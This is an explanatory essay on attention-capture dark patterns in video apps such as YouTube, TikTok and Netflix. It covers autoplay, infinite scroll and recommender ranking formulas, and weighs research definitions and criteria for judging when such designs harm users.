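# Attention-capture dark patterns on recommender-driven video platforms

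## What attention-capture design is and who needs to recognise it

Attention-capture dark patterns are recurring interface designs that lead people to spend more time on a digital service than they want to. Suppose a viewer opens a video app to find out how to cook a dish, watches the recipe, and is still watching two hours later, though she never decided to stay that long. During that time, the app has started each new video by itself (autoplay), added more items whenever she neared the bottom of a page (infinite scroll), and put personalised suggestions under and after each video.

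Both parts of this story have a basis in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app and then worked through possible redesigns in sessions with 13 users. The paper uses cooking from a recipe as an example of a visit with a definite purpose, and one survey respondent described how "just one more" video "becomes a couple hours".

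It is hard to say whether the app wronged the cook. Nobody lied to her, and she could have closed the app at any time. On another evening, tired and with dinner already eaten, she might have wanted exactly this. Lukoff and colleagues found the same split in their design sessions, where people with a specific aim wanted more control over the app and people who only wanted to unwind were content to give it control. A rule that condemns all autoplay would therefore condemn it even on the evening she wanted it, while a rule against deception alone might allow it on both.

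### How viewing time becomes revenue

YouTube is free for most viewers. Advertisers pay to place ads before, during and after videos, so a viewer who watches twelve videos gives the company more ad space to sell, and more data about her tastes, than one who watches a single recipe video and leaves. This arrangement is usually called the attention economy. *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, 2023) describes it as one in which businesses turn attention into a currency and users give their time in exchange for a service.

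*YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports that YouTube earned $11.2 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of YouTube's parent company Alphabet, said in *Q4 earnings call* that YouTube's 2025 revenue from advertising and subscriptions was more than $60 billion.

Video platforms have an incentive to prolong viewing even by subscribers who see no ads. YouTube's paid tier removes the ads, so an extra hour from a subscriber brings in no extra advertising money, but a subscriber who stops watching will probably stop paying eventually. Subscription services compete for time as well. Lukoff and colleagues quote Reed Hastings, as chief executive of Netflix, listing sleep among his company's competitors. The incentive is widespread, but it is not evidence that any particular feature harms anyone. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen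 and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teenagers understand privacy and safety settings, points out that the incentive's effect on design has been easier to demonstrate than "addiction" in the popular sense.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will respond to and ranks them accordingly. According to YouTube's 2021 account, in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page, which not many people used. The later system compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers. If people who like the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, it may recommend jazz to you, even if you have never played a jazz video.

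When the cook's recipe video ends, YouTube chooses what to suggest next mainly from that video; when she next opens the app, it fills the home page mainly from her watch history, as its help pages explain. Two hours of drifting therefore affect what the home page shows her the next day. TikTok's main feed has a similar loop: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026). YouTube says that its recommendations drive more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do, and Lukoff and colleagues cite a figure of over 70 per cent of watch time.

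How a recommender system measures success matters as much as how it makes predictions. By its own account, YouTube at first relied on clicks, but found that people often clicked on videos and then didn't watch them. In 2012 it added watch time, meaning which videos people watched and for how long, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. It later concluded that "not all watchtime is equal". In the same account, a man who had spent over a decade building the system admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only four and five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who did not answer.

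This is the company's own description, and it doesn't give the weight of each signal. Still, it is enough to correct the common belief that the system maximises only watch time. But star ratings measure only how much a viewer valued each video, so the cook might give five stars to every video she saw and still wish she had stopped after the first. Lukoff and colleagues make the same point, that the system is very good at working out which of millions of videos a person is most likely to watch but does not address which of many possible actions, including sleep and dinner, the person most wants to take.

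### Dark patterns, and why attention came last

A dark pattern is a recurring interface design that steers users into acting against their own interests. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the idea in 2010 with an online gallery of examples. Following an earlier review, Monge Roffarello and colleagues divide what such designs extract from people into money, data and attention. A shop that slips an extra item into the customer's basket takes money. A social network that tricks people into sharing private information takes data. A video app that keeps people watching longer than they meant to takes attention, and usually some money and data too, since people who stay longer see more ads and reveal more about themselves.

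Dark patterns can arise without anyone planning to exploit users. Large online services routinely show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and keep whichever version scores better. If the score is minutes watched, the company will keep the version that holds viewers longest, even if nobody there considered what the extra viewing would keep them from doing.

Dark-pattern researchers were late to study attention. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) listed earlier studies that had measured how common dark patterns were in privacy settings, online games and online shopping. Monge Roffarello and colleagues count only one of Brignull's twelve original patterns, the disguised advertisement, as concerning time and attention. They searched the computing literature up to June 2022 for work connecting manipulative design with overuse and found 43 papers, with most of the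 growth in the last five years. Games were a partial exception, because researchers had already described "playing by appointment", in which players must return at times set by the game or lose what they have earned.

Part of the explanation is probably that lost money and lost data leave traces. A researcher can run a program on 10,000 shopping sites and record every false countdown timer without speaking to any shoppers, because whether a timer is false doesn't depend on who sees it. But to judge whether the cook's twelfth video was a loss, the researcher has to know how she had meant to spend her evening. There also isn't always a lie to find. Monge Roffarello and colleagues distinguish designs that deceive from designs that seduce, and a tempting, accurately labelled video at eleven at night is the second kind.

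### Attentional harm, stopping cues and sense of agency

Attentional harm is time or attention spent in ways the user did not intend or later regrets. Lukoff and colleagues use the term to distinguish this loss from the financial and privacy harms in the older lists. Unintended use and regret don't always occur together. People sometimes stumble on a documentary and are glad they watched it, or set aside a whole evening for videos and end up feeling sick of themselves. The cook's case is easy because she has both complaints, but many real cases will involve only one.

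Design can contribute to the harm by removing stopping cues. A stopping cue is a natural break, such as the end of a video or the bottom of a page, at which a person can decide whether to go on. If the next video starts automatically when a recipe ends, the cook has to act to stop watching rather than to continue. Lukoff and colleagues cite earlier research on a children's video player in which the pause at the end of a video helped users set more deliberate limits. Some of their own survey respondents called the end of a playlist a "good place to stop" but described recommendations as endless.

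Sense of agency is a person's experience of initiating their own actions. Psychologists distinguish the *feeling* of agency, which is the perception of control during an action, from the *judgment* of agency, which is made afterwards, when the person attributes what happened to themselves or to something else. During the fourth video, the cook may feel fully in control because she tapped the thumbnail herself. The next morning, she may say that the app kept her watching. Monge Roffarello and colleagues describe a mental state that would produce this gap: people absorbed in a feed lose self-awareness and become less inclined to make deliberate choices, and they typically realise this only in hindsight.

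Evidence about agency therefore depends on when people are asked. The same person may honestly give one answer to a question in the middle of a session and another to a survey the next day. Lukoff and colleagues studied judgments. They also warn that neither kind of report is the same as actual control. For example, many people keep pressing the "close door" button in a lift although it does nothing.

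Loss of agency matters as well as lost time, partly because people value being in charge of what they do. It also tends to accompany harm. In studies that Lukoff and colleagues cite, people who reported less control over their internet or smartphone use also reported more damage from it, such as missed social activities. These studies do not establish whether losing control causes the damage.

### Why screen time is a poor measure

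Hours of use are a poor proxy for what users object to, even though phones already record them, everyone understands them, and a company or a regulator can compare them across millions of people. Lukoff and colleagues report that people who want to cut down usually want something more specific, such as less of Facebook's news feed but not of its groups, or less phone use with the family but not on the bus. A viewer may lose nothing by spending two hours on a cookery course she chose in advance, but she is worse off if twenty minutes of video distract her from the stove and her food burns.

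Measuring only time spent can also hide an improvement. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment with Chirp, an interface for Twitter, that compared changes inside the feed with external aids such as a usage dashboard and prompts to close the app. Only the changes inside the feed increased people's sense of agency, but time spent stayed about the same in every condition.

Giving viewers more control can also increase the time they spend. One participant in the YouTube design sessions complained that without recommendations they would have to search, and so would be in control but "spending more time". Screen time is still a useful measure. If a change to autoplay shortens sessions, that is good evidence that autoplay affects behaviour. But we need evidence about viewers' intentions or regrets to tell whether they wanted to spend the lost minutes watching.

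### Who has to decide

Several groups now have to judge whether a feature captures attention in a harmful way, and they do so at different stages and with different information. Designers decide before release, when the feature is easy to change, and usually with the company's own metrics available. Auditors work from outside the company and can establish how common a design is. One analysis that Dong and colleagues cite examined seventeen very large platforms from a teenager's account and recorded 583 instances of engagement-prolonging design. Such a count shows where these features appear but not which users lost time to them.

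Regulators have to assess the same features against a legal test. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system as features whose risks TikTok had not properly assessed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. "Addictive" here describes the design and is not a medical diagnosis. The Commission's November finding against TikTok concerns users' repeated exposure to videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official who told reporters that this investigation was "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement. Both findings are preliminary. The two complaints are easy to confuse because they involve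 the same recommender system, but a feed can damage someone's mood in ten minutes or waste three hours of their time on harmless videos.

Courts judge the harm to a particular person. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn young users. Dong and colleagues report that the jurors linked the design of the two products to the plaintiff's mental health, which is a more serious charge than lost time.

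Finally, users judge for themselves whenever they look for the switch that turns off autoplay. They know their own intentions best, but they may not trust their own judgement. Dong and colleagues watched 11 teenagers work on their settings, including screen-time controls. The teenagers often recognised that a control was weak but still treated the platform as the authority on what protection should look like.

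It makes sense for whoever is deciding to start by describing the feature, including what happens on screen if the viewer does nothing. The second step is to test that description against a definition of attention-capture design. Naming the pattern should wait until after that test, because a name like "dark pattern" implies harm, and few people who have called a feature that will go on to find it harmless. The next step is to gather evidence that viewers lose time or control in ways they mind, and to find out which viewers are affected and on what kinds of visit. The last step is to choose a response, which might be to leave the feature alone, change its default setting, add an off switch or prohibit it. Someone cooking and someone unwinding on the sofa may need different responses.

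## Describing the feature: autoplay, infinite scroll and endless recommendations

Naming one of these features doesn't describe it precisely enough for another person to check. For instance, "YouTube has autoplay" could refer to either of two features. One starts another video when the current one ends, and the other plays videos inside the home feed while the viewer is still browsing. Android Police explains how to turn off both on the web, where the second has its own setting, "Inline playback", in a separate menu.

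A usable description covers what triggers the next item, what determines which item it is, how long the viewer has to cancel it, whether the feature is on by default, and where the viewer can turn the feature off. It also includes which stopping cue the feature removes or weakens. People who disagree about whether a feature is harmful should still be able to agree on its description.

### Autoplay

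When the cook's recipe video ends, the player shows her the next one and plays it after a countdown unless she stops it. The countdown lasted seven seconds in 2023, according to Monge Roffarello and colleagues, but YouTube may have changed it since, so an auditor would need to time it again. The viewer can tap Cancel. According to YouTube's help page *Auto-play videos*, scrolling past the player or typing a comment or a search also keeps the next video from starting. If she does nothing, autoplay stops only after 30 minutes of inactivity on a mobile network, or after four hours on Wi-Fi, which is enough time for 24 ten-minute videos. YouTube probably set the shorter limit to save people's mobile data.

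The switch for turning off autoplay is easy to find on only some devices. It is at the top of the player on a phone and at the bottom on a computer. On a television, the viewer has to go into Settings, and on a smart display she has to open a separate app and work through several menus. Each device can have its own setting, so turning autoplay off on a phone may not turn it off on a television.

On YouTube, autoplay is off by default for users aged 13 to 17. In 2024 YouTube also stated that it was on by default for adults. The current help page gives only the teenage default, so checking the adult default requires opening a new account.

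YouTube's autoplay is more than ten years old. 404 Tech Support (October 2014) described a new feature that played suggested videos automatically. A Cancel button stopped it once, and a switch above the column of suggestions turned it off for the whole account. Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces, dates the feature to 2015, perhaps because YouTube was still testing it in 2014.

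Autoplay weakens the stopping cue at the end of a video without quite removing it, since a pause of a few seconds remains.

### Infinite scroll and who invented it

Infinite scroll loads new items based on the viewer's position on the page, usually before she reaches the bottom. It has no countdown, and platforms rarely let viewers turn it off. It removes two cues, the bottom of the page and the "next" link she would otherwise have to click.

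Microsoft built infinite scroll before the designer Aza Raskin, whom most accounts credit with inventing it in 2006. Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, says that he and two colleagues built it for Microsoft's image search in 2005. The 2006 date is right for Raskin's version. Matt (2006), in *No more “more” pages?*, a blog post of 19 July, described a news reader with an endless page from Raskin's company, Humanized, and Raskin replied in the comments. Raskin wrote in 2006 that people had pointed him to Microsoft's version after his team came up with theirs, which suggests that the two groups had the idea independently.

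Microsoft's team had a good reason to use infinite scroll for image search, since page breaks are a nuisance for someone comparing hundreds of pictures. People stayed on the first page of results for about 75 per cent of ordinary web queries but only 43 per cent of image queries, and one image searcher went past page twenty before clicking on a picture. Microsoft's "infinite" page ended after 1,000 images.

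Raskin's reasons were similar. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he says he thought he had failed as a designer whenever he asked users to make a choice they did not care about, and that he was "blind" to what companies would do with the idea once they had an incentive to capture attention. Humanized's writing at the time only partly supports this account. His colleague Atul Varma complained in 2006 that a page break interrupts people's reading and "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. Microsoft had already noticed that people looked at more results without page breaks. One reader objected that the pause at the bottom of a page can be useful because it makes people think about what they are looking for. So the designers understood that infinite scroll would keep people on the page, but they saw leaving as an interruption that users would be glad to avoid.

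Raskin had publicly changed his mind by 2018, when he told the BBC that it was as if companies were sprinkling "behavioral cocaine" over their interfaces, as BGR's *Insiders Say They Designed Social Media To Be 'Behavioral Cocaine'* reports. In 2026 he testified against Meta in New Mexico. He explained the missing cue to NPR by comparing it to a wine glass that refills while you aren't looking, so that you never reach the bottom and you drink more.

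His description of the mechanism is more reliable than his estimate of how much time it wastes. He has said that scrolling wastes something like half a million human lifetimes a month, though he added that he did not remember the exact number. Half a million lifetimes of 75 years come to about 330 billion hours, or more than two hours a day for each of five billion people. He therefore seems to be counting nearly all the time people spend on social media as wasted.

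### Endless recommendations

Recommendations are already on the screen, so nothing has to trigger them. YouTube puts them on the home page, beside the video under "Up next", in the Shorts feed and on some channel pages. Running out of new videos from the channels she follows would once have given a viewer a reason to close the app. Recommendations remove that cue because there is always something else to watch.

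The cook can clear the recommendations from her YouTube home page by turning off her watch history and deleting what is there, which leaves only a search bar and a menu. But YouTube also uses watch history to remember where she left off in a half-finished video, so she loses that too. She will probably still see suggestions next to each recipe video, since those depend mainly on what she is watching.

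### What the ranking is trying to predict

A large video platform first picks a few hundred candidates from its catalogue and then ranks them. After YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time, it had to predict how long a person would watch each one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that did this, and The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarises the method.

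Google's engineers used a weighted form of logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of an event, such as a click. They weighted each click by how long the person then watched. Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail 100 times, and five people click and watch for eight minutes each. The weighted odds are 40 minutes divided by the 95 times nobody clicked, or about 0.42. The true average watch time is 40 minutes divided by all 100 times the thumbnail appeared, or 0.40 minutes. The odds are a good estimate of expected watch time as long as clicks are rare.

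Later systems predict several things and combine them. In simple form:

score = *a* × (chance of a click) + *b* × (expected watch time) + *c* × (expected satisfaction)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* matter as much as the predictions. If *c* is close to zero, a platform can truthfully say that it considers satisfaction while hardly acting on it. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou combined their predictions using hand-designed formulas, of which a weighted sum is a simple example. YouTube used a similar formula until it replaced it with a small model that learns how to combine the predictions.

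That model assumes that people go down a list one video at a time, and at each one click, skip to the next or abandon the list. It then ranks each video by

(chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of abandoning the list)) × lift

Lift is the extra long-term reward that YouTube expects if the viewer clicks on a video instead of abandoning the list. The main reward is a measure of her satisfaction with what she watches. Suppose video A has a 20 per cent chance of a click, a 10 per cent chance of making the viewer abandon the list and a lift of 3. It scores 2.0. Video B has a 10 per cent chance of a click, a 2 per cent chance of making her abandon the list and a lift of 2.5. It scores about 2.08, so it ranks first even though A has a higher chance of a click and a higher lift.

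Adding the chance of abandonment improved YouTube's main measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.66 per cent, and the company launched the system on its watch page, then on the home page and Shorts. Each experiment ran for about a week, which is a short time to learn about long-term satisfaction.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system, based on Google's Gemini language model, that YouTube now uses to find candidate long videos and Shorts to recommend. The system learned to predict which video a person would click on next from clicks selected using a reward score. Adding its suggestions to the existing pool raised both views of Shorts and satisfaction by 0.39 per cent. For long videos, views rose by 0.80 per cent and satisfaction by 0.06 per cent. Compared with the older model's suggestions, people spent 28 per cent less time on each long video but watched a larger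 share of it, so the new model was probably suggesting shorter videos that people were more likely to finish.

In its 2026 guidance for video makers, YouTube says its algorithm is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. YouTube groups the signals about each video into appeal, engagement and satisfaction, which roughly mean whether people choose the video, keep watching it and enjoy it. The signals TikTok lists include how long someone watched a video, whether they finished it, and their likes, comments, follows and searches. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker based on a language model and trained for "long-term member satisfaction and business objectives". Neither YouTube's guidance nor TikTok's list includes the weights given to the signals.

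### Which video, or whether to watch at all

Lukoff and colleagues pointed out that ranking videos against one another leaves out alternatives such as sleep. *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, a Search Engine Journal article based on an interview with a YouTube executive, reports that time of day and type of device affect what the system recommends. But the system still compares only videos, so at eleven at night it uses the time to predict which one a viewer would like.

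The formula from Wu and colleagues comes closest to including such alternatives, because it gives a value to abandoning the list. They added this value because a viewer who ignores the suggestions on one page may come back through another. When they set it to zero as a test, the watch page's contribution rose by 0.2 per cent, but YouTube's overall measure fell by 0.46 per cent. The system can therefore learn that pushing suggestions too hard on one page is bad for YouTube as a whole. But the formula still measures the benefit of leaving by what the viewer later does on YouTube, so a good night's sleep counts only if it leads to more satisfying viewing.

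Even a platform that cared only about its users' wellbeing could misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider such a platform, which has to infer what users want from what they do. They compare it to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling it might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

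### A worked example: the chance of stopping

A simple calculation shows how much a weaker stopping cue could matter. Suppose a viewer stops after each video with probability *p*. She always watches the first video, and with probability 1 − *p* she continues and is back in the same position as at the start. The expected number of videos, *E*, therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

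At *p* = 0.25 she watches four videos on average. If a design change lowers *p* to 0.10, she watches ten, which takes her from 40 minutes to 100 if each video lasts ten minutes. The chance that she watches more than twenty videos rises much more sharply, from about 0.3 per cent to about 12 per cent. Anyone who looks only at the average can therefore miss a large increase in the evenings people are most likely to complain about.

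These numbers are invented, and the model is heavily simplified. In it, the viewer is as likely to stop after the first video as after the ninth, although a real viewer may be more tired or more absorbed by the ninth. It treats all videos as the same, and the viewer can leave only when one ends. The model also assumes that the design caused the change in *p*, which only an experiment could establish.

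More importantly, it does not show whether she wanted the extra six videos. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a model in which a viewer has a considered self, who at some point has had enough, and an impulsive self, who sometimes moves on to the next item before the considered self can object. Suppose one viewer wants four videos on average, but after any video has a six in seven chance of going on by impulse. Impulse makes no difference while she still wants to watch, but once she has had enough it adds another six videos on average, so she watches ten. A second viewer who wants ten videos and has no such impulses also watches ten.

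If each viewer values a video she wants at 3 and the same time spent elsewhere at 1, an average visit leaves the first viewer 2 better off and the second 20, though the platform records the same average session length for both. If the value of a wanted video falls below 2.5, a visit leaves the first viewer worse off, and in the model she stops opening the app altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

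### The full-screen short-video feed

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Meta's Reels (on Instagram and Facebook) combine all three features. Each video fills the screen and starts as soon as it appears. Swiping brings up another, and the videos never run out. The recommender system picks each video, and the viewer sees no alternatives beside it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) describes TikTok's feed as a "continuous stream" in which people discover new topics without searching.

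Autoplay works a little differently in swipe-based feeds, where a video usually repeats until the viewer swipes to a new one. On YouTube's watch page, the next video starts without any action from the viewer. Swiping takes little effort, though, and playback doesn't stop if the viewer does nothing.

When people spend 100 minutes in a feed of 30-second videos, the end of a video can hardly be working as a stopping cue, even though it comes so often. A viewer with a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each video would stay for only five minutes on average. To stay for an average of 100 minutes, or 200 videos, she would need to have just a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping after each one.

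This kind of feed also shows how ranking and interface reinforce each other. On a page of twenty thumbnails, a click on one reveals little about the nineteen that the viewer ignored. When she sees one video at a time, the platform can measure her response to each one by how soon she swipes or whether she watches to the end. Better data improve the platform's predictions, which gives her less reason to leave when the next video starts. Meta connects ranking and interface directly. Its *Facebook Video AI system* lists the number of videos a person has watched that "advanced automatically" among the signals used to predict how long that person will watch a video.

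Viewing data can also be misleading. If a viewer leaves the room while autoplay is running, the minutes that follow may look like interest. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Google to correct for a related problem, selection bias in viewers' feedback, which arises because people can respond only to what the system has already shown them.

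An auditor therefore can't assess the interface separately from the content it delivers. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that autoplay's effects depend on the kind of content, just as an attentive host does more harm by refilling the crisps than the salad. Autoplay between lessons in a course the viewer has chosen is in practice a different feature from autoplay between videos picked to appeal to her when her self-control is weakest.

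### Are feeds like slot machines?

Variable reward is a popular explanation for why people keep scrolling. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals repeated an action most persistently when the rewards were unpredictable. Slot machines also pay out unpredictably. According to BBC Science Focus' *Trapped*, social media brings us back in the same way, because we don't know whether something exciting will be waiting for us.

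Five papers in Monge Roffarello and colleagues' review compared these designs to slot machines. The comparison is plausible and fits some of what users report, such as scrolling through posts they have already seen, hoping to find something new. But the papers mostly apply the well-established theory of variable reward to feeds by analogy. A direct test would compare two feeds that were equally good on average, one with its best videos at predictable points and the other with them scattered at random. If people stayed longer with the second, that would be evidence for variable reward. Without such evidence, habit, boredom or the lack of a stopping cue could explain the same behaviour.

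The theory also fits some features better than others. Skinner's result is about rewards strengthening an action. Pulling down to refresh a screen and swiping to the next short video are such actions, but ordinary autoplay requires no action that a reward could strengthen, so the missing pause is a simpler explanation of its effect. Recommender systems also differ from slot machines in that YouTube and TikTok try to make every video one the viewer will like, whereas casinos don't try to make every spin a winner. An auditor can safely write that "the viewer does not know what the next item will be", but should leave out "works like a slot machine" unless there is evidence for it.

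### A form for describing a feature

The form below lists these points as fields and is filled in for one feature on each of three platforms. Every entry also needs a date, a device, a country and the age on the account, because the answers differ with all four. The settings change often, so anyone who relies on the form should check its entries against the current app.

| Field | YouTube: next video | TikTok: For You feed | Netflix: next episode |
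|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the next item | The video ends and a countdown runs out | The viewer swipes, and the new video starts at once | The episode ends and a countdown runs out |
| What determines which item it is | Mainly the current video | A personalised ranking | The order of the series |
| Time to object | Seven seconds in 2023 | None before the video starts | To be timed on the device |
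| Default | Off at ages 13–17; on for adults in 2024 | On | On |
| Off switch | In the player on phones and computers; in Settings on televisions | None for the feed itself | In each profile's playback settings |
| Other controls | Cancel button; turning off and deleting watch history | "Not interested" button; feed reset; daily time limit | Separate switch for previews that play while browsing |
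| Stopping cue affected | The pause after a video | The end of a video and the end of the list | The pause between episodes |
| If the viewer does nothing | Videos continue for up to 30 minutes on mobile data or four hours on Wi-Fi | The same video repeats | Episodes continue until Netflix asks whether she is still watching |

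## Deciding whether a design counts: definitions and criteria

Two auditors can fill in that form identically and still disagree about whether autoplay is an attention-capture dark pattern, because they use different definitions. In 2021, Lukoff and colleagues suggested a working definition of the term as designs that manipulate users into spending time and attention in an app against their best interests.

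Whether a design counts depends almost entirely on how "manipulate" and "best interests" are defined. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulating people means subverting their decision-making, rather than forcing them (coercion) or openly appealing to their judgement (persuasion). They disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur and colleagues report that Susser and others think it does, while Wood and Noggle think an open but irresistible incentive can also manipulate. YouTube's countdown and Cancel button are in plain view, so anyone who calls autoplay manipulative probably has to agree with Wood and Noggle.

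Some evidence supports their view. A study cited by Monge Roffarello and colleagues found that people were generally aware of dark patterns but still poorly equipped to resist them. If knowing about a design doesn't protect people from it, its influence can't come entirely from concealment.

The term "best interests" raises the question of who decides what they are. A doctor might rank sleep above comedy videos every night. Lukoff and colleagues lean towards the user's own long-term goals, which avoids that kind of paternalism but doesn't help much when the user has conflicting goals, such as getting up early and having an hour to herself.

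### The 2023 definition and its five criteria

Two years later, Monge Roffarello and colleagues, including Lukoff, published a longer definition. It covers recurring interface designs that hold people's attention by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, "often leading the user to lose track of their goals". Users also tend to feel less aware of time and less in control, and to regret the visit afterwards. This definition replaces "best interests" with effects that researchers can ask users about.

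The paper breaks this definition into five criteria. Two concern how the design works:

- It exploits known psychological biases.
- It automates the user's experience.

Three concern what happens to the user:

- She loses track of her goals.
- She loses her sense of time and control.
- She regrets the time she spent.

For video, the most relevant bias is probably the preference for an immediate reward over a long-term goal. Autoplay also benefits from inertia, since the viewer has to act to stop it. Employers use the same inertia when they enrol staff in a pension by default, which most people regard as helpful. Monge Roffarello and colleagues also make this comparison, saying that a nudge and a dark pattern can use the same psychology but differ in whether people would choose the result after thinking about it. Showing that a design exploits a bias is therefore weak evidence, on its own,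 that the design is a dark pattern.

Automation matters because it can cause a state of absorption that psychologists call normative dissociation. Daydreaming and getting lost in a film are examples, and many people enjoy both. The criterion therefore targets absorption in activities that the person finds meaningless. It also overlaps with good design, because designers usually try to remove unnecessary steps. In a study of streaming platforms included in the 2023 review, Chaudhary and colleagues found several helpful features that could become harmful, and warned that autoplay may become habit-forming after prolonged use.

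Losing track of a goal is different from losing control, though the two often happen together. A viewer who opens YouTube to learn a guitar chord and ends up watching football has lost track of her goal, but she may have chosen every match deliberately. Someone with no goal can still lose control. Monge Roffarello and colleagues quote a study in which one person kept flipping from one social media story to the next "to just waste time rather than actually viewing it".

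Regret has the most precise definition of the five. A person feels it when what she did was worth less to her than what she could have expected from doing something else. If *V* is the value of the viewing and *A* is the expected value of the alternative, she regrets the viewing when

*A* > *V*

Suppose the cook values a late documentary at 4 and the sleep she gave up at 6. She regrets watching the documentary even though she enjoyed it. Another viewer also values it at 4, but he would otherwise have been lying awake, which he values at 1, so he has nothing to regret. The criterion therefore depends on what a person would otherwise have done as well as on the app. It will tend to leave out people whose alternatives are poor, such as someone who is ill or lonely, even if the app has captured just as much of their attention.

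Monge Roffarello and colleagues do not say how many criteria a design has to meet. It can't be all five, because their list of patterns includes Grinding, in which a game makes players repeat a tedious task to unlock a reward. That is close to the opposite of automation. The word "often" also suggests that the three effects are typical but don't have to occur every time. The criteria have uneven support in the literature. Of the 43 papers they reviewed, 26 discuss the exploitation of psychology and only eight discuss regret.

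A sensible minimum is one mechanism and one effect. This fits their list, which leaves out countdown timers on shopping sites because the main harm is financial, even though the timers use time pressure to get people's attention. Requiring a mechanism excludes products that people simply regret using, and requiring an effect excludes harmless convenient features.

### Deception and seduction

Four of the eleven pattern types in the 2023 review are deceptive and seven are seductive. A deceptive design gives the user a false belief, for example by sending messages that appear to come from a friend who never wrote them. LinkedIn paid a $13 million settlement over invitation emails of this kind. Seductive designs, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and tempting recommendations, offer short-term satisfaction and need not deceive the user.

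Deception is easier to judge than seduction because an outsider can check the message against the facts, such as whether a friend really sent an invitation. The effect of seduction varies from person to person, and with each person's mood and self-control. No user wants a fake invitation, but people sometimes want to be seduced, as when they open YouTube to relax and hope that something will tempt them.

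Monge Roffarello and colleagues compare the difference to public health, where nearly everyone supports rules against lead in drinking water but taxes on sugary drinks are controversial. The comparison works because someone who buys a sugary drink, unlike someone who swallows lead, gets something they wanted. People disagree about how much is too much, and they can't settle that with a definition.

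Earlier researchers mostly avoided the problem. Mathur and colleagues collected nineteen definitions, only one of which mentions seduction, and they objected that it does not explain what makes an interface seductive. The 2023 criteria partly address this objection by replacing a vague property of the interface with questions for its users.

The division into deceptive and seductive designs is useful, but some designs don't fit neatly into either category. A recommendation with a misleading thumbnail both tempts and deceives. "Playing by appointment" is one of the seven seductive types, but it works by threatening players with a loss, which is closer to coercion. An auditor should therefore classify each screen individually rather than rely on the category assigned to its type. The distinction seems to matter to users. In the survey by Lukoff and colleagues, people disliked it when the app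 openly worked against their interests, and felt more strongly when they thought it had also misled them.

### Rival tests

Mathur and colleagues found little agreement among nineteen definitions of dark patterns from researchers, lawmakers and public bodies. Eight do not address the designer's role, and ten mention neither a benefit to the service nor a harm to the user. People who disagree about whether autoplay is a dark pattern may therefore agree on the facts but apply different definitions.

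Colin Gray and colleagues published the best-known definition based on the designer's intent in 2018. As Mathur and colleagues classify it, designers must deliberately use their knowledge of human behaviour, the design must deceive users, and users must be harmed. Autoplay fails this test even if managers provably wanted people to stay up all night, because it doesn't deceive the viewer. Of the 86 dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues coded, Monge Roffarello and colleagues count only 22 that have deception even as an optional feature, so requiring deception excludes most of them. It also excludes Nagging, one of the 2018 paper's own patterns, in which an app keeps interrupting the user with the same request.

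If a definition requires intent but not deception, autoplay might count as a dark pattern, but only someone who can find out why the company built it could tell. A court can demand internal documents, while an outside auditor usually has only the app. *Dark Patterns and the Emerging Threats of Deceptive Design Practices* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2023) lists the role of intention among the questions that researchers still had to settle.

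**What the design does to autonomy.** The same paper quotes California's privacy law, which covers interfaces that substantially subvert or impair "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice, regardless of a business's intent". The law concerns choices about personal data, so it does not govern autoplay, but its wording would work as a general test. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Gunawan's *Dark Patterns and the AI Era*, similarly bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

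Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that EU rules on dark patterns are best understood as protecting the autonomy of consumers who have biases. This matters for autoplay because perfectly rational viewers would press Cancel whenever they wanted to stop, and so would need no legal protection from it.

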